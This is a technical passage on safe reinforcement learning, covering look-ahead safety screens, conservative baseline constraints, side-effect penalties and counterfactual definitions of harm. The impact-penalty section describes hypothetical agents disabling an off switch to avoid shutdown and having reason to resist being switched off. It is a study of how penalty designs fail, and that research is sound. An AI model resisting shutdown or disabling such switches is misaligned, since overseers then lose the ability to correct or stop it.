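Looking a few steps further ahead, instead of using the set, can still admit an action that makes a violation unavoidable. An n-step check admits an action if some continuation avoids a violation for n steps, counting the action itself, which means the next state has to be in Zₙ₋₁. A three-step check would have rejected the acceleration at 10 cells. But if a car at speed 4 is 14 cells from the wall, a four-step check allows it to accelerate, which leaves it 9 cells away at speed 5. Even under full braking, it then has 5, 2 and 0 cells left, and it crashes on the fifth step.

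A five-step check is exact if the car's top speed is 5, but no fixed number of steps is enough if the car has no top speed. For any n, a car that accelerates to speed n + 1 and then has one cell less than it needs to stop crashes only on step n + 1, so an n-step check misses the crash.

A short look-ahead also endangers cars that start in safe states. Under a one-step check, a car parked 3 cells from the wall can accelerate twice. It is then at the wall with speed 2, and no action passes the check. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that a weaker check shrinks the set of starting states from which the system is certain never to run out of admissible actions. They also simulated a controller that replanned every tenth of a second. When it checked for collisions only two steps ahead, it crashed from some states where full braking would have prevented a crash. When it checked ten steps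 ahead, it kept the car safe from almost all recoverable states. Ten steps is one second, which is how long their car takes to stop from 10 metres per second.

Thomas and colleagues assume that every dead-end state leads to a violation within H* steps, whatever the agent does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) makes the same assumption. If it holds and the check's model is right, looking H* steps beyond the proposed action catches every dead end. For a car, the stopping time gives a bound for H*, but in many systems nobody knows H*. Thomas and colleagues tried horizons of 5 and 10 steps on simulated robots and used 10 because it worked slightly better.

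The delay matters even without a screen, when the designer tries to deter the agent with a penalty. Thomas and colleagues replace everything after a violation with a reward of −C at every step for ever. They prove that the best policy avoids dead ends if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H* − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough when violations follow within 10 steps. If they can take 500 steps, it has to exceed 151. The result applies to the optimal policy, so it doesn't protect an agent that is still learning.

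Runs of fixed length need no assumption about dead ends, because the check only has to reach the last step. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) applies the backward procedure from the end of the run and gets a different set for each step. For example, a car at speed 5 with 5 cells left is in no danger if the run ends after the next move. In one task in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an aircraft flies for only 20 steps, so looking further ahead is unnecessary.

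Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann prove a related result in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*, for controllers that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. They show that, for a broad class of linear systems and any closed and bounded region strictly inside the recoverable set, a long enough horizon lets the controller keep meeting the constraints from every state in that region. However, their controller minimises a cost that draws the system towards a resting point, while a screen has to handle whatever the learner proposes, which may include full acceleration towards the wall.

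With infinitely many states and actions, even checking every finite horizon may not show that an agent can stay safe forever. Suppose an agent must choose one of infinitely many corridors, of lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on, each ending at a cliff. It can survive any given number of steps by choosing a long enough corridor, but it can't survive forever. Bertsekas constructs a system with this property and shows that it can't arise when there are finitely many states and actions. It also can't arise when the permitted states and actions form closed, bounded sets and the next state depends continuously on both.

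Thomas and colleagues note that a learned model feeds its own imperfect predictions back in as inputs, so its errors compound over a longer horizon. Computing power also limits how far ahead a system can look, as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) acknowledges. A short look-ahead can be enough even when a violation becomes unavoidable many steps before it happens, if the predicted path must end in a state already known to be recoverable.

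### A safety layer that looks one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, built a well-known screen that looks only one step ahead. They wanted a learner for systems such as data-centre cooling that would never violate a limit, even during training. Each limit applies to a measurable safety signal c, such as a temperature, which must stay at or below a constant C. A small neural network learns from logged data how sensitive the signal is to each component of the action in the present state. If g(s) is the vector of these sensitivities, the predicted signal after action a is

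c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)ᵀa.

When the learner proposes an action μ, the safety layer looks for the closest action whose predicted signal is within the limit. Because the model is linear in the action, the answer is a short formula:

a* = μ − λg(s), where λ = max(0, [c(s) + g(s)ᵀμ − C] / [g(s)ᵀg(s)]).

If the prediction for μ is within the limit, λ is 0 and the action passes unchanged. Otherwise, the layer moves the action just far enough to meet the limit. With several limits, the layer calculates λ for each and corrects for the limit with the largest λ.

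Dalal and colleagues tested the safety layer on four simulated tasks, two in which a ball follows a target inside a box and two in which a spaceship flies to a target between walls. They trained the sensitivity model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. In ten training runs per task, the learner with the safety layer never violated a limit. Penalising the learner for going near the walls did not prevent violations at any margin they tried. In the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the layer found a good policy, partly because the others kept hitting walls and restarting.

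The proof of the formula assumes that an admissible action exists, but the car can reach a state where none does. Let the action be the new speed u, and let the signal be minus the remaining distance, with a limit of 0. The linear model is then exact, with g = 1, and the layer outputs u or the remaining distance, whichever is smaller. It admits speed 5 at 10 cells and speed 4 at 5 cells. With one cell left, it outputs speed 1, but the car is moving at 4 and can't go slower than 3. The calculation doesn't include the limit on how hard the car can brake.

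The layer can fail in other ways. If the action affects the signal only after a delay, g(s) is zero and the formula divides by zero. This would happen if the car moved first and changed its speed afterwards. The formula is also valid only when at most one limit requires a correction at a time, so a correction for one wall may push the agent into another. The model also predicts no change in the signal when the action is zero, although a spaceship with its engines off keeps drifting.

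Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be intractable in an arbitrary MDP, where actions can have long-term effects. They restrict their claim to physical systems in which one or a few corrections are enough, given "reasonable slack" in the limits. Their tests provided this slack. The ball's box ran from 0 to 1 in each direction, but the layer began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. The agent also set the ball's velocity directly, so the ball had almost no momentum to carry it into a wall. The spaceship did have momentum, but a gap of 0.05 was enough with walls 1 unit apart.

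Adding slack to a one-step check can make it safe, but the slack has to cover the worst case. For a car with a top speed of 5, the layer would need a margin of 10 cells. It would enforce the same margin at speed 1, when the car can stop without moving another cell. The recoverable set requires only enough room to stop from the car's current speed.

The results depended heavily on the tasks. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) later reported that the same kind of layer failed to reduce violations during training on simulated robots. The robots' highly nonlinear dynamics made the linear predictions inaccurate, and the method did not ensure that a safe action would exist.

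Dalal and colleagues expected real systems to keep a conservative controller as a further safeguard that takes over near the limits, and they saw their layer partly as a way to make such takeovers rarer. Like any other backup policy, that controller has to take over while the system can still recover.

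## Which baseline should an action be compared with?

The conservative constraint compares a learner's reward with its baseline's, but in an MDP the baseline's reward depends on the state, which the learner's own actions affect. Suppose a learner has run the warehouse for a month and left the shelves nearly empty. The old ordering rule would earn little from there, but if it had been used all month, the shelves would be well stocked. The constraint has to specify whether the baseline is evaluated from the state the learner reached or from the state the baseline would have reached.

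### Four versions of the constraint

Garcelon and colleagues weigh four ways of carrying the constraint over to an MDP.

The version that looks most like the bandit formula uses long-run averages. The gain g of a policy is the average reward per step that it would earn if it ran for ever. If the learner follows policies π₁, π₂, … at steps 1, 2, …, the constraint becomes

g(π₁) + g(π₂) + … + g(π_t) ≥ (1 − α)·t·g(baseline).

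A policy may earn much less than its gain before it reaches its long-run behavior, which this constraint ignores. Suppose a shop assistant can work at either of two counters. Staying at a counter earns 1.2 a step, and walking to the other earns nothing. "Work at the left counter" and "work at the right counter" are both policies with a gain of 1.2. A learner that switches between these policies at every step always walks and earns 0, but the constraint counts it as earning 1.2 a step.

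A stricter version compares the rewards the learner actually received with those the baseline would have received. No learner can be sure of meeting it, because even one that follows the optimal policy from the first step can fall short through bad luck. Garcelon and colleagues note that allowing for luck would require slack of order √t, which loosens the constraint over time. If luck moves each reward by about 1, it moves the total by about 10 after 100 steps and about 100 after 10,000. With α = 0.1 and a baseline that earns 1 a step, the constraint already permits losses of 10 and 1,000 at those times, so the slack matters most early on. Du and colleagues could use received rewards in a bandit because their baseline's reward was constant or had known positive limits. In an MDP, there is also no way to observe what the baseline would have received on a run the learner controlled.

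The third version removes the effect of luck by comparing the learner's expected total with the baseline's. The learner's average covers every possible run, including those in which different data would have led it to choose different policies. This comparison accounts for how the learner's states drift from the baseline's, but the learner can't check it with data from only one run. It could estimate the MDP and rerun its algorithm many times in simulation, but Garcelon and colleagues reject this because the computation would be prohibitive and the model's errors would add up over the t simulated steps. If the error per step shrank as 1/√t, for example, the error in the total would still grow as √t.

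Constraining the full expectation also allows some runs to do badly, which would worry most firms. A learner that earns 1.2 a step in half of all runs and 0.6 in the other half averages 0.9, which is just enough when α = 0.1. A firm gets only one run, so it could earn 0.6 a step even though the learner meets the constraint.

Garcelon and colleagues settle on an expectation that takes the policies actually played as given:

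E[r₁ + … + r_t | π₁, …, π_t] ≥ (1 − α)·E[r₁ + … + r_t | baseline].

Both sides of the constraint start from the same state. The average is taken over random rewards and transitions, but not over the learner's random choice of policies. The learner above would therefore violate the constraint in half of its runs. Because the choice of policies depends on random data, an algorithm can satisfy this version of the constraint only with high probability.

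Of the three versions that measure what the learner earns, only this one can be checked from data. The learner knows which policies it followed and for how long, so it doesn't have to simulate its own decisions. For each policy, it takes the least favourable MDP within its confidence intervals and works out what the policy would earn there. Garcelon and colleagues show that a policy followed for T steps earns at least

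T·g − span,

where the span measures how much the policy's total reward can depend on the state it starts in. For the shop assistant, the span is 1.2, the reward lost by starting at the wrong counter. A policy followed for a single step is then credited with 1.2 − 1.2 = 0, exactly what it earns by walking. For the baseline, Garcelon and colleagues assume that the gain and span are known from past operation. Their algorithm, CUCRL2, applies this test before it tries a new policy.

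Things are simpler when the task comes in episodes of fixed length that always restart from the same state. If V(π) is the expected reward of policy π over an episode, the constraint after k episodes is

V(π₁) + … + V(π_k) ≥ (1 − α)·k·V(baseline).

This is the bandit constraint applied to a whole policy instead of a single action. Each restart undoes the learner's effect on the state, so an action can make later steps in the same episode worse but can't affect the next episode that way.

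### A deviation that seems to pay

Suppose the baseline earns a reward of 1 per step and α is 0.1, so the requirement grows by 0.9 per step. The learner proposes a deviation that earns 1.2 once, then leaves the agent in a worse state for ten steps. The baseline earns only 0.5 per step in that state and returns to 1 per step afterwards.

| | Reward | Requirement | Change in budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
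| Deviation, 1 step | 1.2 | 0.9 | +0.3 |
| Baseline in the worse state, 10 steps | 5.0 | 9.0 | −4.0 |
| Total, 11 steps | 6.2 | 9.9 | −3.7 |

A one-step check covers only the first row, where the budget rises by 0.3, so it allows the deviation. Over all the rows, the deviation lowers the budget by 3.7. Each ordinary baseline step adds 0.1, so the learner needs 37 of them beforehand to cover the loss. If it starts with an empty budget, it breaks the constraint on the second step, when the budget drops from 0.3 to −0.1.

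Garcelon and colleagues point out that returning to the baseline always adds to the budget in a bandit but may not in an MDP. Here, each of the ten steps after the learner returns to the baseline reduces the budget by 0.4, because the requirement still grows as if the learner had never left the baseline, while the learner has to run the baseline from a worse state.

If the worse state were permanent, the budget would fall by 0.4 a step forever, and any savings would eventually run out. The deviation would lead to a dead end under the conservative constraint, just as accelerating did for the car. Garcelon and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every policy eventually reaches every state, so no damage is permanent. That assumption may be reasonable for a warehouse, which can always restock, but not for a robot that can break its own arm.

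### From the start or from here

There are two ways to compare against the baseline. A from-start comparison uses what the baseline would have earned if it had run from the first step. A present-state comparison uses what it would earn from the state the learner has reached. All the versions that Garcelon and colleagues consider are from-start comparisons, except the one based on gains.

The choice of baseline can change the results greatly. Suppose the screen in the example required only 0.9 times what the baseline earns in the current state. In the worse state, the requirement would drop from 0.9 to 0.45 per step, and each baseline step there would add 0.05 to the budget. After 11 steps, the budget would have risen by 0.8, even though the learner had caused a loss that should have reduced it by 3.7.

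A more careful present-state comparison includes future rewards. Let V_b(s) be the undiscounted value of following the baseline from state s, and let Q_b(s, a) be the undiscounted value of taking action a in s and following the baseline afterward. Over the 11 steps, V_b is 11 before the deviation and Q_b for the deviation is 6.2, so the comparison shows a loss of 4.8 before the agent takes the action.

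Even this comparison leaves out harm already done, because it judges each action against what the baseline would achieve from the current state. Suppose a course of treatment involves 20 decisions, and the only reward is the patient's recovery at the end. The screen admits any action that leaves the patient at least 90 per cent of the chance of recovery that the standard treatment would give from that point on. If every action reduces the chance by the full 10 per cent allowed, the chance falls to 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, of its starting value after ten decisions and to 12 per cent after all 20, even though every action passed the screen. A from-start comparison with the same α would have rejected the second such action, which cuts the chance to 81 per cent of its starting value.

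A screen that makes a present-state comparison always has an admissible action, because the baseline's own action has a gap of zero in every state, however bad. This property, called recursive feasibility, holds only because the screen ignores past losses. With a from-start comparison, which counts those losses, the learner can reach a state in which even the baseline breaks the constraint.

An identity links the two comparisons. For a learner that follows policy π from state s₁ until the end of an episode,

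V_b(s₁) − V_π(s₁) = E[sum over t of (V_b(s_t) − Q_b(s_t, a_t))],

where the expectation is over the states and actions on the learner's own path. Researchers call this the performance difference lemma. To see why it holds, split Q_b into the immediate reward and the expected baseline value of the next state. On average, each term of the sum is then

V_b(s_t) − r_t − V_b(s_{t+1}).

When the terms are added up, each V_b(s_{t+1}) cancels with the V_b at the start of the next term. This leaves V_b(s₁) minus the learner's expected total reward, which is the left-hand side. In an episode of fixed length, V_b and Q_b cover only the remaining steps. With discounting, the term for step t has weight γ^(t−1).

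In the example, the deviation contributes a gap of 4.8 and the ten baseline steps contribute nothing, so the sum is 4.8. This equals the difference between the 11 the baseline would have earned and the 6.2 the learner earned. The constraint allows a loss of 0.1 × 11 = 1.1, and 1.1 − 4.8 is again −3.7.

A screen can therefore use only the present state and still track the total loss correctly, provided it adds up the gaps instead of judging each one separately. If it only caps each gap, the total loss can reach the cap times the number of steps, which is 10 for a cap of 0.01 over 1,000 steps. Some learned screens apply a threshold to each gap, a method called advantage-based intervention.

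Adding up the gaps requires good estimates of Q_b along the learner's path, which may include states the baseline seldom visits. For example, a firm's records cover how its old ordering rule performs with well-stocked shelves, but may include few days when the rule had to recover from empty ones. The estimates are therefore likely to be least accurate in the states where the learner's exploration has done the most damage.

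A bandit has only one state, so the gap is r(b) − r(a) and both comparisons give the same answer.

### Doing nothing as the baseline

Researchers who study side effects faced the same choice. They worry about agents whose reward covers only the task, so that a robot told to cross a room quickly has no reason to avoid a vase in its way. A common remedy is a penalty for changing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent

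reward − β × (deviation of the current state from a baseline state),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, the baseline in this work is usually a state or trajectory from which to measure change, whereas the conservative constraint uses the baseline's value as a standard of performance. This difference turns out to matter.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. It works well if nothing else in the world changes. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi irreversibly changes the starting state, so an agent penalised for deviating from that state has an incentive to prevent it. Agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt on their way to the goal under both of the deviation measures that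 the paper recommends. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent no longer stops the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the rescued vase stays intact. In the tests, agents with several versions of this penalty took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

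The conservative constraint also compares the learner with a baseline followed from the start, but it limits only how far the learner's reward may fall below the baseline's. A learner that does better than the baseline therefore has no incentive to undo its improvement.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, moved to a present-state comparison, which they call the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step only. Their penalty uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to earn each of them:

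penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|.

The agent now receives the penalty for rescuing the vase only once, at the moment of the rescue, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, agents with this baseline avoided both stealing the sushi and breaking the vase, whichever penalty they were given.

Comparing with a single step of inaction creates a new problem when effects are delayed. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, it would have broken under the stepwise baseline too, so the agent is never penalized. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250.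 Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, whereas comparing with actually being shut down would give 250. The version of their agent that used this simple comparison failed the test.

Both groups fix this by looking further ahead. They compare what happens if the agent takes the action and then does nothing for several steps with what happens if it does nothing the whole time. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at one later time, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the differences over all later times.

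### When doing nothing is the wrong default

Looking ahead helps only if doing nothing is a sensible baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues admit that it may not be. If the driver of a car on a winding road does nothing, the car will crash and any coffee in it will spill. A driving agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) make the same point about any task that needs continuous control, and regard the design of safe baselines for such tasks as an open problem.

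Following the road would be a better default than doing nothing, but someone has to specify it for each task. The conservative constraint also requires a specified baseline, a policy already known to be acceptable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents Turner and colleagues' penalty with a designated baseline action, so the designer can choose something other than inaction. For office software agents, doing nothing is often a reasonable baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses inaction as the baseline to decide which actions an insurer should price. An action counts if it changes a designated external record or system in a way that doing nothing would not, and if the agent can't freely and instantly reverse the change. Examples include payments, sent emails and database writes.

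Lindner and colleagues also argue that offsetting is sometimes what the designer wants. They use an example from later work by Krakovna and colleagues, in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline with look-ahead, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not the agent then closes the door, so it has no incentive to close it.

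The performance difference lemma helps explain why. The gaps in the lemma have a sign, so an action that repairs damage has a negative gap, which offsets the earlier positive one. The side-effect penalties drop the sign. Krakovna and colleagues' preferred measure can count only losses, so closing the door earns no credit. Turner and colleagues' measure counts gains and losses alike, so it can add a further penalty for closing the door. They penalize gains because an agent that escapes being shut down gains many options, and a measure that gave credit for gains would reward the escape.

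Krakovna and colleagues later proposed returning to the inaction baseline, which permits all offsetting, and rewarding the agent for every step on which the task stays completed. The agent would then close the door and leave the rescued vase alone. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent harmful offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. Many tasks also have no clear point of completion, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither inaction baseline is satisfactory and that the field needs a new one.

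In a world that is sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action soon leads to a state very different from the one inaction would have produced. A strong penalty on this difference stops the agent from acting at all, while a weak one allows real damage. Comparing values instead of states reduces this problem, since two very different states can be equally good.

### Harmful compared with what?

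Definitions of harm need a baseline too. Philosophers commonly define an action as harmful to someone if that person would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this into a formula by comparing the action with a specified default action. The harm is how much more utility the person would have had under the default, counting only cases where the default would have been better.

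Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both result in 80 per cent survival, because half of the patients Treatment 1 doesn't cure recover anyway. If the default is "no treatment", Treatment 1 harms nobody, but 10 per cent of all patients are killed by Treatment 2 when they would have survived without it.

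| | Survival | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment | Net gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No treatment | 50% | – | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% | 30% |

Richens and colleagues prove that the gain in expected utility over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. A conservative constraint depends only on this net gain, so it rates the two treatments equally. Telling them apart requires knowing how the same patient would have fared under each option, which no trial can measure directly.

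*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares outcomes with a default utility instead of a default action. Under its definition, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below their default utility in place of a better one. In the paper's example, a diner who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters expect a tip and the default includes one, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip. A companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), uses the default utility to measure how large a harm is.

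They object that if the baseline is a default action, an agent who takes the default can never cause harm. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction to the drug. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor's action is compared with itself and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that any action causes zero harm when compared with itself, and that using an action as the default doesn't imply approval of it. To find out whether the drug harmed the patient, one should compare giving it with giving no drug.

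They answer with their own counterexample, in which Bob has $1, Alice steals some money from his credit card, and Eve, out of pity, gives him the same amount. If the default is $1, Bob ends up at the default and Alice has done no harm, which seems wrong. They also object that *Quantifying Harm* compares an action with the best alternative in each case. Treatment 1 then counts as harmful, because 16 per cent of patients die under it but would have survived under Treatment 2.

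The objection about Bob also applies to the conservative budget. The budget is a running total, so gains cancel losses even when they fall on different people. This is acceptable when a company weighs its own revenue, but not when the rewards are the health of different patients. A default action keeps each harm separate, but it has to be the right default, and neither group offers a general rule for choosing one. Beckers and colleagues regard the lack of a rule as a strength, since people who disagree about whether a harm occurred can at least see that they are using different defaults.

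These examples mostly involve a single decision. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) applies counterfactual harm to an MDP. At each step, the method estimates the probability that the chosen action gives the patient a worse immediate outcome than a reference action would have given in the same state, and subtracts a penalty proportional to that probability. On a dataset of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, a learner without the penalty had an estimated outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 27 per cent. With a moderate penalty, the outcome fell to about 5.1 and the harm rate to between 8 and 11 per cent. The range reflects different assumptions about how a patient's outcomes under two treatments are correlated, which the data can't determine. The treatments recorded in the data had an outcome of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38 per cent, both worse than either learner's.

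This is a present-state comparison, and it covers only the immediate outcome. In the ten-step example, with the baseline as the reference, the deviation earns 1.2 against 1, so it counts as harmless. At each of the ten steps after it, the baseline action is compared with itself, so the measured harm is zero even though the run loses 4.8. The harm penalty would therefore not discourage the deviation, though Li and colleagues' learner might still avoid it because the learner also maximises the total outcome over time.

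*Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) describes another way harm can go unnoticed. In its hypothetical example, strong antibiotics for tuberculosis give at least half of patients a better outcome than no treatment, and weak antibiotics give at least half a better outcome than strong ones. Yet at least two thirds of patients do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A hospital that made each accepted treatment the new baseline would approve both changes and miss this harm.

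The circle arises because the comparison counts how many patients do better or worse but ignores by how much. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing expected utilities, which can't produce a circle because each treatment has a single number. On their simple scale from 1 (death) to 6 (a full cure without side effects), all three options score 3.5. The conservative constraint also rules out circles, but only while its baseline stays fixed. If a learner adopts each new policy as its next baseline and α is 0.1, five changes can reduce its reward to 59 per cent of the original baseline's.

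## How can a learner stay close to a baseline policy while it explores?

Garcelon and colleagues extended the budget check from conservative bandits to MDPs. Their algorithm for systems that run without restarts, CUCRL2, screens whole policies because the value of an action, such as an order or a dose, depends on the actions that follow it.

### Screening a whole policy

CUCRL2 divides the run into phases and follows a single policy in each. At the start of a phase it takes five steps.

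1. It updates its confidence intervals for the rewards and transition probabilities, and with them the set of MDPs that fit the data.
2. It finds the policy with the highest gain, or long-run average reward, in any MDP in the set. This optimistic policy is the proposal.
3. It finds the lowest gain, g⁻, that the proposed policy has in any MDP in the set.
4. It makes a pessimistic estimate of the total reward so far. An exploratory phase of T steps counts as T·g⁻ − span, where the span corrects for the starting state. Baseline phases count in the same way, with the baseline's known gain g_b and span.
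5. It checks whether this total and the proposed phase together would meet the conservative constraint. If so, it follows the proposed policy until the phase ends. If not, it follows the baseline.

The last step depends on how long the coming phase will be, which nobody knows in advance. A phase ends once some pair of state and action has occurred about as often during the phase as in the whole run before it, because the learner then has enough new data to revise its model. CUCRL2 therefore adds a cap: a phase may last at most one step longer than the previous one. If the previous phase took T′ steps, the proposal passes when

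estimated budget so far + min{0, (T′ + 1)(g⁻ − (1 − α)g_b)} − span ≥ 0.

If the proposed policy might earn less than the constraint requires, the test assumes the longest possible phase. If the policy would earn more, the test does not count the surplus, because the phase might end after one step. The proof uses this form of the test, but the formula in the paper's main text omits the factor 1 − α for past phases.

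The learner does not check each action within a phase. A policy's gain already includes the later effects of its actions, which reduces the risk of skipping these checks. A policy that repeatedly took a reward of 1.2 and then spent ten steps in a worse state would have a low gain and would use up the budget accordingly.

Baseline phases are also more useful here than in a bandit, because every month under the old ordering rule provides data about demand that helps the learner evaluate any other rule. In the bandit example, the company learns nothing about the other landing pages by showing one it already knows.

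### How the test behaves in a warehouse

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse that holds at most 6 units and faces uniformly random monthly demand. The baseline restocks to 4 units whenever the stock falls below 4. With rewards scaled between 0 and 1, the baseline earns an average of 0.565 a month, against 0.603 for the best policy. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 70,000 months each.

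CUCRL2 at first lost reward at the same rate as the baseline. It then alternated between the baseline and exploratory policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2, the same learner without the test, reaching that stage sooner when α was larger. CUCRL2 met the constraint at every α in the experiment, while UCRL2 often broke it during the first 15,000 months, especially when α was small.

The correction for the starting state accounts for part of the slow start. It subtracts the baseline's span, 0.651, from the estimated budget for each baseline phase. If α is 0.1, each baseline month adds 0.0565, so a phase has to last 12 months to increase the estimated budget. The first phase lasts one month and later ones grow by at most a month at a time, so the estimated budget stays negative until at least the end of the 23rd phase, after 276 months. The true budget is positive from early on, because the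 baseline loses nothing when one baseline phase follows another. In the experiment, the learner re-evaluated its past policies with the latest data at every phase, which makes the estimate less pessimistic but invalidates the proof of the regret bound.

The corrections continue throughout the run. Under the cap on phase length, T steps contain at least about √(2T) phases, so 70,000 months contain at least 374. This is one reason the proven limit on the number of baseline steps is of order √T, whereas Conservative UCB's limit grows only logarithmically. The total regret is still of order √T, as it is for UCRL2.

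A harder test modelled the maintenance of a machine with several components, using 121 states and 4 actions. The baseline earned 0.82 against an optimum of 0.89, and α was only 0.001. UCRL2 violated the constraint 53 per cent of the time during the first 140,000 steps and let the whole system fail several times, whereas CUCRL2 never violated it.

### When every episode starts afresh

If every episode has the same length and starts from the same state, each policy has a fixed expected reward per episode. Each episode is then one round of a bandit problem whose options are policies, and returning to the baseline always adds to the budget.

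An ordinary bandit algorithm would still be hopeless here, because there are too many policies. With 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, ways to assign an action to every state at every step. The conservative version of UCB-VI, a standard learner for such tasks, avoids trying them one by one because a single model of the MDP serves to evaluate them all. It works backwards from the last step and calculates a pessimistic value for each state:

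v(s) = estimated reward − b(s, a) + estimated average of v(s′),

where a is the policy's action in s, s′ is the next state, and b(s, a) is an allowance for uncertainty that shrinks as the learner gathers data on that action. The learner adds up these values for its exploratory episodes, adds the known value of the baseline for the others, and compares the total with the requirement, just as in a bandit.

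Garcelon and colleagues prove that the number of baseline episodes then grows only logarithmically. They also ran a small simulation in which an agent crosses a 3-by-4 grid with a pit. The agent is penalised for falling into the pit, but it is back at the start in the next episode. With α = 0.05, ordinary UCB-VI violated the constraint in 83 per cent of the first 300 episodes.

### How much budget does exploration need?

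The BudgetFirst method for bandits builds up enough budget to cover all the regret the learner might accumulate over the whole run. *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a far smaller budget is enough.

Let V_b be the baseline's value and Δ the amount by which the best policy exceeds it. The constraint requires (1 − α)V_b per episode, which is αV_b + Δ less than the best policy earns. Suppose an ordinary learner's regret after n exploratory episodes is at most C√n, where C depends on the size of the problem. Its shortfall against the requirement is then at most

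C√n − (αV_b + Δ)n.

This expression rises at first, because the learner makes many mistakes early on. It then falls, because n grows faster than √n. Its highest value is

C² / [4(αV_b + Δ)],

and this is all the budget the learner needs, however long the run. Since each baseline episode adds αV_b, dividing by αV_b gives the number of baseline episodes.

For the landing pages, V_b is 0.5 and α is 0.1. If the best of four alternatives earns 0.6, Δ is 0.1, and C is about √4 = 2, ignoring logarithms. The shortfall peaks at 6.7 after 44 exploratory rounds, which 133 baseline rounds are enough to cover. BudgetFirst would need 4,000 baseline rounds for a run of 10,000 visitors, and more for a longer run.

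The same calculation works in reverse and gives a lower bound. The exploratory episodes of a conservative learner amount to an ordinary learner's run, and in some environments every ordinary learner has a regret of at least ξ√n, for a constant ξ that plays the role of C. The shortfall in such an environment reaches the order of ξ²/(αV_b + Δ), and only baseline episodes can pay for it. Each of them loses Δ compared with the best policy. Up to constant factors, the regret over T episodes is therefore at least the larger of

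ξ√T and ξ²Δ / [αV_b(αV_b + Δ)].

With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, ξ² is about H³SA. The corresponding term in the bound for conservative UCB-VI contains H⁵S²A, which is larger by a factor of H²S. That factor is 1,200 on the grid with the pit, which has 12 cells and 10 steps per episode. Yang and colleagues remove this factor, up to constants and logarithms, with a sharper analysis and a better underlying learner.

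Building up exactly the margin needed before exploring requires knowing Δ, which a learner rarely does. LCBCE, a second algorithm in the same paper, does not need Δ. It tracks the margin built up by the baseline episodes and explores whenever pessimistic value estimates for its exploratory policies show that this margin covers their shortfall. Its regret is of the same order as the first algorithm's.

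### A limit for every episode

A budget doesn't protect individual episodes, each of which may be a different patient's treatment. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the policy in every episode to have an expected reward of at least γ, a threshold somewhat below the baseline's value.

Savings don't help under this rule, just as they didn't under the stage-wise constraint for bandits, so the learner again mixes the baseline with a less cautious choice. The algorithm, StepMix, first finds an optimistic policy. It then builds a series of candidate policies that follow the baseline for the first few steps and the optimistic policy for the rest, and calculates a pessimistic value for each. Suppose an episode has three steps, γ is 2.2 and the values are as follows.

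| Baseline steps | Optimistic steps | Pessimistic value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 2.5 |
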